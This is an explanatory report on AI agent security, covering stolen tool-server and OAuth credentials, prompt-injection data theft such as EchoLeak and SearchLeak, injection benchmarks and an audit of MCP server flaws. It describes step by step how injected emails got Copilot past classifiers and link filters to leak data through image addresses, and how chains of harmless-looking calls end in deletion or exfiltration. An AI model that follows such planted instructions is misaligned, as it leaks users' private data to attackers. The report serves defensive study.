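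Smithery didn't check that the folder was inside the submitted project, so the setting had a path traversal flaw. The researchers needed a folder that the account running the build could read in full, which ruled out the whole disk, and that contained their own recipe at a location they could predict. A folder above their project met both conditions and turned out to be the build account's home folder.

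The researchers used one build to list the files there and another to read the file where Docker stores logins. That file contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud company that hosted the tool servers for Smithery. The build machine needed the token to upload finished images to Fly.io's image store.

Smithery's token had permissions for both Fly.io's image store and the interface that controls its machines. Fly.io uses a single type of credential for the two, so only the permissions attached to a credential keep access to them separate. The researchers used the token to list 3,243 applications, most of them tool servers and some of them parts of Smithery's own service. They also ran a harmless command as administrator on one server. When they recorded the traffic reaching a server, they found a request containing an API key for the Brave search engine.

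GitGuardian concludes that an attacker could have collected secrets for hundreds of services from thousands of customers. It projects this from very few servers, but the projection is fairly safe because the token worked on all of them and most MCP servers use long-lived keys.

Fly.io runs each application in a hardware-virtualised machine, which isolates it more strongly than an ordinary container would. The isolation made no difference here because the token was accepted by Fly.io's control interface, which can run commands inside those machines by design. A token limited to the image store would have been much safer, though it might still have let an attacker replace other customers' images and wait for Smithery to start servers from them.

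GitGuardian reported the flaw on 13 June, and Smithery acknowledged it the same day. Smithery replaced the token and partly fixed the flaw on 14 June, then completed the fix on 15 June. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had abused the flaw, and *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers* (French, 2025) reports none either. GitGuardian published its account on 15 October.

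### A GitLab tool server that uploaded its own token

Companies use GitLab to keep their code and run the jobs that build and release it. `gitlab-mcp`, the most popular community-made tool server for GitLab, has more than 200,000 downloads and gives agents over a hundred tools. Pluto Security's *How We Made a GitLab MCP Server Hand Us Its Own Access* describes two ways to steal the access token the server uses.

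One of the server's tools attaches files to a GitLab project. The tool takes a file path and uploads the file at that path, and the server did not restrict which paths it would accept. Operators give the server its GitLab token in an environment variable, and Linux exposes a process's environment variables as a file. Anyone who could call the tool could therefore make the server attach its own token to a project, and then download the attachment.

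With the project's example deployment settings, the server ran in a container as administrator, accepted connections on all of the machine's network addresses, and didn't require a login. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could therefore call the tool directly, without needing a prompt injection.

The attacker also didn't need to escape from the container, which kept the host's files out of reach. Pluto Security lists the system's password file among the files an attacker could read, but in a container that file is the container's own copy, which usually has no working passwords. The valuable secret was the token, which had to be in the container because the server couldn't work without it. Even a network rule that let the container contact only GitLab would not have prevented the theft, since the token was sent out as an ordinary GitLab attachment.

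An attacker who could reach the server could already use its tools with the token's authority, but a stolen token keeps working until somebody revokes it, even after the operator takes the server off the network. It also permits everything its owner may do in GitLab, including actions for which the server has no tool.

The other flaw was a form of SSRF that let a caller make the server send its token to an address the caller chose. It affected only operators who had enabled a feature for setting the GitLab address in each request.

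Pluto Security reported the upload flaw on 8 March 2026 and the SSRF flaw on 7 June. Version 2.1.27, released on 22 June, blocks both reported attacks. The flaws score 9.8 and 9.6 out of 10. Like the flaw in Microsoft Agent Framework, neither had a CVE number when Pluto Security published its account.

The repaired server won't start in this network mode if other machines can reach it and the operator hasn't set a login token. The operator can override this only with an option whose name includes "dangerously". OX Security had proposed something similar for STDIO launches, and this fix suggests the idea is practical, at least for one server. The example deployment also no longer runs as administrator or accepts connections from other machines.

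However, the developers didn't change the upload tool, which still accepts any path in version 2.1.27. An agent that follows an injected instruction could probably attach the server's environment variables to a project, and an attacker who can read that project would have the token. Running the server under an ordinary account doesn't prevent this, because a process can normally read its own environment.

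### Where tool servers keep their secrets

Developers put keys in environment variables to keep them out of code that they may share or publish. The program that uses a key can still read it, and so can anyone who can make that program read files.

Most MCP servers receive their keys as environment variables or command-line arguments, according to *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* by the security company Trail of Bits. The host application often reads these from a configuration file that stores the keys in plain text. Trail of Bits saw this pattern with the official servers for GitLab, Google Maps and the Postgres database. On a Mac, every account on the computer could read Claude Desktop's configuration file. Backup software may also copy such files to cloud storage.

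Some users type a key into the chat for the model to pass to a tool server. This puts the key in the model's context, where a malicious tool server may be able to get it. The host application may also save the conversation. Trail of Bits found that Cursor and Windsurf kept conversation logs that any account could read.

A community-made server for the design tool Figma had both problems. It accepted the user's token through a tool call and saved it in a file that other accounts could read and, depending on the system's settings, change. An attacker who could change the file could replace the token with one for their own Figma account and so get the victim to save confidential designs there.

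Trail of Bits recommends the operating system's encrypted credential store when a service doesn't support OAuth. This protects a key against other users, stray backups and tools that can read any file. It helps less if an attacker runs code inside the tool server, because the server must be able to retrieve the key. Credential proxies and short-lived tokens, covered under hardening, work better in that case.

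An unrestricted file-reading flaw in the retailer's ticket server would expose the helpdesk token. If the agent process keeps its keys in environment variables, an attacker could probably read those too, because the server and the agent process both run as `agent`.

### The theft of the Drift tokens

Researchers found the Smithery and GitLab flaws, and there is no public evidence that criminals used either. In August 2025, however, thieves used tokens held for Drift, an AI chat agent, to take data from many companies. Drift chats with visitors to a company's website and helps its sales staff find customers. According to The Record, Salesloft, a maker of sales software, had acquired Drift the year before, and companies typically connect Drift to Salesforce, a cloud service for customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections.

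Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) says that a group it calls UNC6395 used the stolen tokens to export large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The group automated the exports with a Python program. Google's Tyler McLellan says in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the thieves access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

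Google counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce referred to only a "small number of customers". By September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected by the theft, according to The Hacker News (2025). The true number is probably well above 22, because companies don't always announce such losses, but Google's figure does not establish that the thieves took data from all 700.

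The thieves copied records about customers, users, sales opportunities and support cases. They then searched the copies for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. People sometimes paste credentials into support cases when asking for help. Larsen and colleagues believe the thieves mainly wanted credentials. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, had not seen anyone use the collected credentials by the time CyberScoop's article appeared. The thieves deleted their query jobs, but this did not affect the logs, so companies could still check them for signs of the theft.

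Salesloft hired Mandiant to find out how the attacker had obtained the tokens. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to the company's GitHub account from March to June 2025, and used it to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. The attacker later entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took customers' OAuth tokens. Mandiant's final summary adds that the attacker used GitHub access tokens to search for secrets, and stole secrets kept in environment variables.

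The attacker may have used those secrets to enter the cloud environment, but Salesloft doesn't say so. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker entered the GitHub account, how they reached Drift's cloud environment, or why the tokens were stored there. Mandiant's summary doesn't cover most of this.

Salesloft initially believed the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Google reported that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read email from a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised.

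The attacks on Salesforce data stopped when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Salesloft later invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens by replacing keys it managed centrally. It couldn't revoke the API keys that some customers had used to connect Drift to other services, so those customers had to revoke their own keys in those services.

### Klue, Railway and the thefts of late 2026

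A very similar theft took place in June 2026 at Klue, which Martin describes as an AI platform for information about competitors. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* reports that on 11 June an attacker used a stolen GitHub token to add code to the service that connects Klue to its customers' systems. The code collected the customers' OAuth tokens. Salesforce alerted Klue the next day, and Klue shut down the affected containers and replaced the OAuth credentials the same morning.

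According to a *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's regulator, the stolen tokens covered Salesforce, HubSpot, SharePoint, Google Drive and Slack, among other services. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) lists the security companies Huntress, Recorded Future, Tanium and Jamf among the victims. The thieves copied business contacts, price quotes and sales notes from Huntress, then emailed its staff to say they had the data. Huntress traced the break-in to a credential that Klue had created for a prototype integration and left active after abandoning the project. CrowdStrike, which investigated for Klue, couldn't determine how the attacker got the GitHub token.

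In October 2026, an attack on the hosting company Railway began much as GitGuardian's researchers had begun at Smithery. The attacker used a previously unknown flaw to partly escape the file isolation around a build. This let them read some files on a host machine shared by several customers' builds and obtain a credential that the build servers used (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, *Incident Report*, 2026).

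Railway intended that credential only for build work, but an internal job-scheduling system also accepted it. That system kept histories of earlier builds, including some of their environment variables. The attacker also copied Railway's source code, which made it easier to find further ways in. By the time Railway removed the attacker on 21 October, the attacker had decrypted customer variables from up to about 100,000 workspaces, or 1.85 per cent of the total.

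Railway believes the attacker wanted keys for AI models to resell access. Unauthorised use of the stolen keys cost about $740,000, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000 in fraudulent*.

Railway was one of at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents that month, according to *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026). The public reports describe attackers looking for stored environment variables, especially those containing AI keys. After one breach, somebody tested stolen keys within 30 minutes of the reported theft. Thieves later used one key for about 800,000 model calls in 30 hours.

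*Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) counts another twenty related incidents disclosed in the following three weeks. Several companies have published few technical details, so it isn't clear how many of these attacks began the same way, but the advice to customers was often similar. The hosting company Northflank told customers to assume the attackers had decrypted every environment variable (KIberblick, *Northflank*, 2026). Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs and agents, also disclosed that an attacker had accessed some customers' variables (Allam, *Security Disclosure*, 2026).

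Airbyte moves data between companies' systems and also runs an MCP service. Tricot (2026), in *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident*, reports that an attacker got in through weaknesses in Airbyte's public endpoints and accessed stored customer credentials. The incident affected up to about 20 per cent of Airbyte's cloud customers. The company has since replaced long-lived credentials with short-lived ones, but its MCP service was still offline in early December.

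### What isolation did in each case

| Case | Where the credential was | Did isolation fail? | What the credential opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smithery | File on the build machine | No, the build process copied the file in | Hosted applications, mostly tool servers |
| GitLab tool server | The server's own environment | No | Everything the token's owner could do in GitLab |
| Drift | Drift's cloud environment | Not publicly known | Customers' Salesforce data and some email |
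| Klue | Integration service | No sign of it | Customers' accounts in Salesforce and other services |
| Railway | File on the build machine | Partly | Internal build systems |

The only known isolation failure was at Railway, and it was partial. At Smithery, software on the host moved files across the boundary, as Semantic Kernel's download function did. Klue's containers ran the attacker's code as part of a legitimate service, so they had nothing to block.

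Containers and virtual machines are still useful on a shared platform because they should stop an attacker from moving directly from one customer's tool server to another's. But isolation can't protect a secret from the program that has to use it. Once a token leaves its container or virtual machine, whoever holds it can usually use it from anywhere.

A credential may also give its holder control over the isolation itself, as Smithery's did. McCarthy and Ramati describe an attack on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines on which the Kubernetes software starts and manages containers. The attacker stole a token from an application's container and used it to create a new container with access to the host machine's disk. From there, the attacker collected every other application's token on that machine, one of which led to control of the whole cluster. The attack would have worked even if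 the original container's isolation had no flaws.

An operator therefore needs to know what each credential in a container can do outside it, including whether it can start or change other containers. For the retailer, the helpdesk token is a bigger concern than the container's isolation, because the token works from any machine unless the helpdesk restricts where connections come from.

### Was Drift just an ordinary supplier breach?

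Nothing in the public account suggests that the theft depended on Drift being an AI agent, as CyberScoop's headline called it. The thieves didn't deceive a model or send Drift a chat message. Cory Michal, AppOmni's security chief, told CyberScoop that the abuse of OAuth tokens and connections between cloud services had long been a known blind spot. If Drift had been a scripted menu with no language model, the thieves could have stolen the same tokens and exported the same data. By this reasoning, the case belongs in a discussion of suppliers, and including it here makes agents look more dangerous than they are.

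The objection is right about the cause. The Drift breach doesn't show that attackers can easily manipulate models, or that companies lose more data through AI agents than through other software. Neither do the flaws in Smithery and the GitLab server, which were unchecked file paths, an over-privileged token and a missing login.

An agent's threat model should still include such thefts. If thieves took the OAuth token that the retailer's email vendor holds for the support mailbox, they could read the mailbox without using the agent, and the retailer could not prevent this by choosing a better model or removing a tool. Someone who assessed only the agent's four tools would miss this risk.

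The Drift theft also shows that a threat model listing only execution surfaces is incomplete. The thieves used the tokens directly to export the Salesforce data, so none of Drift's software had to run. The retailer therefore needs to list both the components that run and the credentials that exist because of the agent, including those held by suppliers.

Agents may make this problem larger, because an agent can do more with access to more systems, which gives companies a reason to grant more tokens. None of these cases measures that effect. Airbyte had a similar store of credentials simply because its business is connecting systems.

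The model matters more once an attacker controls a tool server. With Smithery's token, an attacker could have changed what thousands of servers returned to the agents that used them. An ordinary program would usually treat a changed reply as bad data, but a model may follow instructions in it. An attacker who controlled only a search server could try to make the retailer's agent send email, even though that server never held the mailbox token.

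## Data theft through permitted tools: EchoLeak and the prompt-injection tests

An attacker can also steal data without controlling a server or holding a token. In June 2025, the company Aim Security disclosed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot pass an employee's private data to an outsider. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a company's email, files and chats. The attack, called EchoLeak and listed as CVE-2025-32711, did not run any of the attacker's code or break into any process.

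### How one email got data out of Copilot

Only a company's employees can use its Copilot, but outsiders can get text to the model by emailing an employee. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches that employee's mailbox, documents and chat history and gives the model whatever seems relevant, which can include an outsider's email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim's researchers exploited this.

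The attacker's email had to turn up in one of these searches. The researchers wrote a long email with sections on subjects employees often ask about, such as onboarding and leave, and put the same instructions in each. When an employee later asked about one of these subjects, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The instructions were to take the most sensitive information in the model's context and put it into a web address on the attacker's server.

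Copilot works with the employee's own access, so it could already read this information, which made it a confused deputy.

Microsoft had several safeguards, and the researchers got past them all. A classifier checked incoming text for prompt injection, but it missed this email, which addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise a less common way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but these included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched any address it received, so the browser contacted Teams, which then contacted the attacker. The browser checked only the first address, as in the SSRF cases.

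The filters failed, but the components that moved the data all did their ordinary jobs. The search found relevant text, the model followed instructions, the browser loaded an image, and Teams fetched an address. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so the attack didn't need a tool for sending messages.

Aim calls the attack "zero-click". The employee had to ask Copilot a question, but didn't have to open the email or click anything. The email also included an instruction to its recipient never to refer to it, so Copilot didn't cite it as a source. The employee would have seen at most a broken image.

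Aim reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June, so customers had nothing to install. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now strips this style of link and embedded images from outside content. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while NVD gave it 7.5.

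Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft runs the service and could check its own records, so its statement is better evidence than a lack of customer reports. But such thefts are hard to spot, because Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns that after a successful injection, the log "just shows a successful, authorized API call".

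The only known attackers to use EchoLeak were researchers, and the method wasn't entirely new. Willison (2025) describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate when they call EchoLeak the first known case of an attacker weaponising prompt injection to take data from an AI system in production.

### Why displaying an answer sends data out

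Data can still leave when an answer is displayed. If the page shows formatted text, the answer can include an image, written as a web address that the browser visits to load it. The browser sends the full address to the server named in it, and the server's owner can read that address even if no image exists there. A model that writes the address therefore determines what the browser sends.

Suppose the injected paragraph in ticket 4812 makes the support agent add an image to its answer, with an address on the attacker's server that ends in another customer's phone number. When the support worker's browser displays the answer, it requests the image and so sends the number to the attacker. This would still work if the retailer removed the agent's email and fetch tools, because the browser isn't one of the agent's tools. The attack fails only if the page doesn't render images or the browser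 blocks images from unapproved sites.

Links can carry data in the same way, although somebody has to click them. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, reported in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link as invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon stopped rendering links in its Q assistant to address a similar problem. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defence that tracks where data came from, therefore treats the agent's answer as one of the places where data can leave.

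Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak didn't permanently close this channel. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) described another way to steal data through the display of Copilot's answers. The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's own site that contained instructions, which Copilot treated as the user's request. Copilot then searched the victim's mail and put an email's subject line, where security codes often appear, into an image address.

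Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it acted only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so it requested the image before the safeguard acted. The list of approved sites included Bing, whose image search used Microsoft's own servers to fetch the attacker's address. Varonis concludes that software must clean an answer while displaying it, and that any approved site that fetches addresses for others could be used to leak data.

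Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists this flaw, CVE-2026-42824, as fully mitigated and not exploited. It rates the severity as critical but gives a score of only 6.5. The score is based on an attack that requires user interaction, and it excludes harm beyond the vulnerable component.

An agent that fetches pages can leak data before it displays anything. In the ShadowLeak attack, also from 2025, researchers hid instructions in an email to a user who had connected Gmail to ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The agent found private data in the inbox and requested a URL that contained the data. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and their company's monitoring might show no trace of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and there was no public evidence of victims.

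Willison attributes these attacks to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. The support agent has all three. Its helpdesk token gives it access to every customer's tickets, customers write much of what it reads, and data can leave by email, through the fetch tool or through the worker's browser.

### From AgentDojo to Agent Red Teaming

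EchoLeak shows that this kind of theft is possible, but not how often a model would follow the attacker's instructions. Researchers have measured that rate in simulated settings, mostly with tools much like the support agent's.

For *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built four simulated settings with 74 tools between them. One covered email, calendars and a cloud drive, and the others covered the chat service Slack, travel booking and online banking. An agent might have to summarise a day's appointments or pay a bill. The researchers placed an attacker's instructions where a stranger could plausibly put them, such as in an email in the inbox, and gave the attacker a goal, such as having the agent send a security code to an outside address.

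AgentDojo pairs each of its 97 user tasks with every attacker goal in the same setting, for a total of 629 test cases. Ordinary code checks the simulated accounts afterwards to determine whether an attack succeeded, for example by checking whether money moved. Using a language model as the judge would have been risky, because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the judge.

The attacks succeeded less than 25 per cent of the time against the best-performing agents of the time, but success rates varied widely. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack setting succeeded in 92 per cent of cases, perhaps because the attacker controlled much of what the tools returned. One travel attack never succeeded, because the agent had to both book an expensive hotel and email the user's personal details, and it often did only one of these.

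Debenedetti and colleagues also tried having the model choose its tools before it read any outside text. This reduced the attack success rate to 7.5 per cent, but it couldn't help in the 17 per cent of cases where the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack. For example, an agent that has to read and send email for its task can use the same tools to leak email. AgentDojo has since grown to more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

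AgentDojo used attacks written by its own research team, most of them generic. In a public competition in March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute offered about $170,000 in prizes for making agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, using simulated tools. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed on every type of behaviour tested.

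The success rate was about 3.4 per cent per attempt. It was 12.7 per cent per user session, presumably because a session could contain several attempts. Participants succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions when they hid instructions in material the agent would read, compared with 5.7 per cent when they typed them into the chat. The gap was widest when they tried to make agents take forbidden actions, at 36.8 per cent against 4.2 per cent. An operator who tests only what users type would therefore miss the more successful kind of attack.

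The researchers then built the Agent Red Teaming benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one attempt, the attacks worked for 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours, depending on the model. With ten, they worked for nearly 100 per cent on most models. These rates are high partly because the benchmark includes only attacks that had already worked on some model. But attacks often worked on models other than the one they were written for, and more capable models weren't consistently safer.

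### Chains of harmless-looking calls

A permission check usually considers one tool call at a time. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks in which every call before the last looks harmless. In one example, the attacker asks the agent to compress a document into an archive, then to delete the original because the archive contains a copy. The attacker then asks it to save space by deleting all archives, which destroys the only remaining copy. An attacker might similarly ask the support agent to open a ticket, summarise it and email the summary to a supposed colleague whose address belongs to the attacker.

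The researchers used language models to generate 483 such chains of two to six calls and ran every call in a simulated setting to confirm that it worked. They then tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1. By the attacker's third request, the final harmful step had succeeded in 91.2 per cent of cases on average. The models recognised and refused the attack less than 4 per cent of the time.

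The attacker in these tests spoke as the user, as somebody with a stolen account could, so the results don't measure prompt injection through a ticket or web page. The attacker also knew the available tools and data in detail. The researchers wrote the earlier part of each conversation so that the agent appeared to have already carried out the harmless steps.

The chain accounts for only part of the headline success rate. In the 390 cases where the researchers tested both approaches, the chain succeeded 95.1 per cent of the time, and asking for the last step alone succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time. Many of these 2025 models would do the harmful thing when asked directly. GPT-4.1 also helped create the attacks and judged whether they had succeeded, which could have introduced errors that a human judge would have caught.

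The researchers also ran a smaller test with real MCP tool servers for files and web browsing, in which the attacker had to find out what data was there. The chains succeeded in 35.5 per cent of cases, compared with 12.5 per cent when the attacker improvised. This result is probably a better guide to what an outsider could have achieved with GPT-4.1. It still shows that checking each call separately leaves a gap, because there is no reason to refuse any call before the last.

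Newer models also have trouble when an attacker's instructions come through the user. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Claude Code has a shell, which the support agent lacks, but defences that look for conflicts with the user's wishes have little to detect when the user appears to be asking for the action.

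### How to read a low success rate

Published success rates for prompt injection through outside content have fallen sharply. Anthropic reports that single attempts to attack its Claude Opus 4.7 in the Agent Red Teaming benchmark succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time. In June 2026, it reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

Claude models eventually did so well on Agent Red Teaming that Anthropic tested Opus 5 on a newer benchmark instead, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site. Gray Swan, Anthropic and the British and American government AI institutes developed the newer benchmark, which has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. A single attempt at an attack on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time.

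For an operator, the relevant question is whether any attempt will succeed, and an attacker can send a support desk as many tickets as they like. Suppose one attempt succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, so if the attempts are independent, *k* of them all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a *p* = 0.1 per cent chance of success and the attacker makes *k* = 1,000 attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.999^1,000, or about 37 per cent. The attacker therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

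But real attempts aren't independent. The table compares the formula with published results for several Claude models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, the Opus 4.7 figures from Anthropic, and the rest from TechFeed. The figures come from several tests, so they can't be used to rank the models.

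| Model | One attempt | Published rate after more attempts | Rate the formula gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen, without extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

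The formula's estimate is too high every time, although rounding could explain much of the gap for Opus 4.7. This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If one agent in ten always follows an injected instruction and the other nine never do, the average success rate is 10 per cent, and the formula predicts 65 per cent after ten attempts. But the true figure stays at 10 per cent however often the attacker tries.

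Real differences between scenarios are less extreme but still large. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reports 50 attempts on each of 21 scenarios, with a small open-weight model as the agent. Attacks succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in seven scenarios and never succeeded in three others. An operator usually can't tell in advance which group their agent belongs to, so the average is a poor guide to any one deployment.

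An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can improve the next one, so the chance of success may rise with each try. Attackers can also practise on their own copy of an agent, or on a different model, because attacks that work on one model often work on others. The first malicious ticket the retailer receives may be the thousandth version the attacker has written, in which case a benchmark's single-attempt success rate may far understate the chance that it works.

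Attack success also depends on the type of agent. All 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the same model controlled a screen, it was the easiest target in the table, with an attack success rate of 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with extra safeguards. The retailer should therefore look for results from agents that call tools and read outside text, and ignore headline figures from coding.

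The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but a true success rate of 2.3 per cent per scenario would still produce that result about one time in twenty. That estimate also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped run a more recent public competition on injection through outside content (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), so developers probably know these attacks well and can train against them. Doing so makes their models safer, but operators learn less about how the models would handle methods nobody has submitted. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

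An attacker can also send one message to many companies. The expected number of successes is the success rate multiplied by the number of targets, whether or not the attempts are independent. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, a message sent to 1,000 companies would succeed at one of them on average. But many companies use the same few models, so successes would probably come in clusters. Most messages might work nowhere, while one that worked at the retailer could work at hundreds of other companies on the same day.

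## How common the flaws are: an audit of 10,121 tool servers

An injected instruction can do more harm if the tool it reaches also has a flaw. The cases so far don't show how common such flaws are, but surveys of public tool servers give a better idea. For *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the code of 10,121 MCP servers with SCAN-MCP, a program they built to find flaws within single tools and across tools on the same server.

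The audit started with 17,972 project records collected from GitHub and four MCP directories between April and July 2025. It excluded 3,699 with dead links or no verifiable server, 3,450 that offered no tools, and 702 duplicates. The remaining 10,121 servers offered 90,200 tools, most of them written in TypeScript or Python.

### How SCAN-MCP finds flaws

SCAN-MCP first has to find the code behind each tool, which is difficult because developers declare tools in many ways. A language model proposes the function that handles each tool, and ordinary code checks the proposal against the source. SCAN-MCP then gathers that function and the other functions in the project that it calls. SCAN-MCP couldn't match about 11 per cent of the tools to their code, so it left them out.

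Next, a language model marks where outside text enters a tool and which operations could do damage with that text, such as writing a file or running a command. If the text might reach one of those operations, SCAN-MCP records a possible flaw within that tool.

Conventional code analysis follows calls between functions, but the tools in a chain don't normally call each other. The agent's model selects each tool while the agent is running, so the link between two tools doesn't appear in the code. SCAN-MCP therefore uses a language model to check, for every ordered pair of tools on a server, whether the first could supply something to the second, such as a file, or make the second possible. Ordinary code then joins the linked pairs into chains of up to four tools and keeps only those that start with untrusted input and end in a dangerous operation.

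For each remaining candidate, the language model writes a report describing an untested attack and an observable effect it should have, such as creating a new file. Zha and colleagues count a report as confirmed only if a person carries out the attack in an isolated virtual machine and sees the predicted effect.

SCAN-MCP produced 27,123 reports. Broken access control includes tools that can reach too many files, and injection includes tools that run an attacker's commands.

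| Category | Within one tool | Across several tools | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 4,933 | 4,178 | 9,111 |
| Injection | 6,384 | 2,285 | 8,669 |
| Insecure design | 2,547 | 1,070 | 3,617 |
| SSRF | 2,836 | 231 | 3,067 |
| Others | 2,001 | 658 | 2,659 |
| Total | 18,701 | 8,422 | 27,123 |

To check SCAN-MCP's reports, Zha and colleagues drew a random sample of 100 servers, balanced by directory and programming language. The tool had produced 150 reports on these servers, and the analysts confirmed 124, or 83 per cent. Some of the other 26 may also be real, because the analysts couldn't test attacks that needed an account or storage service they didn't have.

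The other analysers tested on the same servers were right much less often than SCAN-MCP. Semgrep, which matches code against fixed rules, was right in 27 of 141 reports, and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard in 70 of 191. The language model without SCAN-MCP's other steps was right in 64 of 126.

### Attacks that need several tools

The analysts confirmed 19 of the 20 chain reports in the sample, on nine servers. To test whether the earlier steps were necessary, they called the last tool of each chain alone, from the same clean starting state and with the same privileges. They tried ordinary, repeated and encoded inputs, and none of the 19 effects occurred. This is good evidence that the danger came from combining the tools, although an input they didn't try might have produced the effect with the last tool alone.

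One confirmed chain works against an agent without a shell. A browser-automation server had separate tools for opening a page, clicking on it and uploading a file. An attacker could have the agent open the attacker's page, click its file-chooser button, and supply the path of a private file on the host. In the test, the file reached the attacker's server. Opening and clicking seem to affect only the browser, and browsers normally upload files. The server's vendor first considered the report outside the project's security scope, but about two weeks later it fixed the problem by changing how the upload tool handled file paths.

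The figure of nine servers in 100 is one of the few here that describes servers instead of reports. With sampling error taken into account, it suggests that roughly 5 to 16 per cent of the servers in the collection had a chain that SCAN-MCP could find and a person could reproduce.

SCAN-MCP looks only for chains within one server, so it would have missed the attack that combined Anthropic's Git and Filesystem servers. An agent connected to several servers may be exposed to many more chains. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 popular agent applications, each with its full set of tools, and confirmed 365 flaws, 302 of which needed more than one tool. In Zha and colleagues' sample, chains made up 19 of 124 confirmed findings. Some of the difference is probably because *ChainFuzzer*'s method was designed to find chains.

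### What the totals leave out

The sample wasn't typical of the collection, so we can't assume that 83 per cent of all 27,123 reports, or about 22,400, are real flaws. The sample had 1.5 reports per server, compared with 2.7 overall, and only a quarter as many chain reports per server. Servers with 50 or more tools produced 31 per cent of all chain reports but none of the chain reports in the sample. The analysts' success rate might be quite different on such large servers.

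Several reports can also describe the same flaw. Zha and colleagues merged reports that had the same code version, final tool and type of flaw, which left 25,511 groups. A flaw in a function that five tools share could still appear in five groups, and nobody has counted the distinct flaws.

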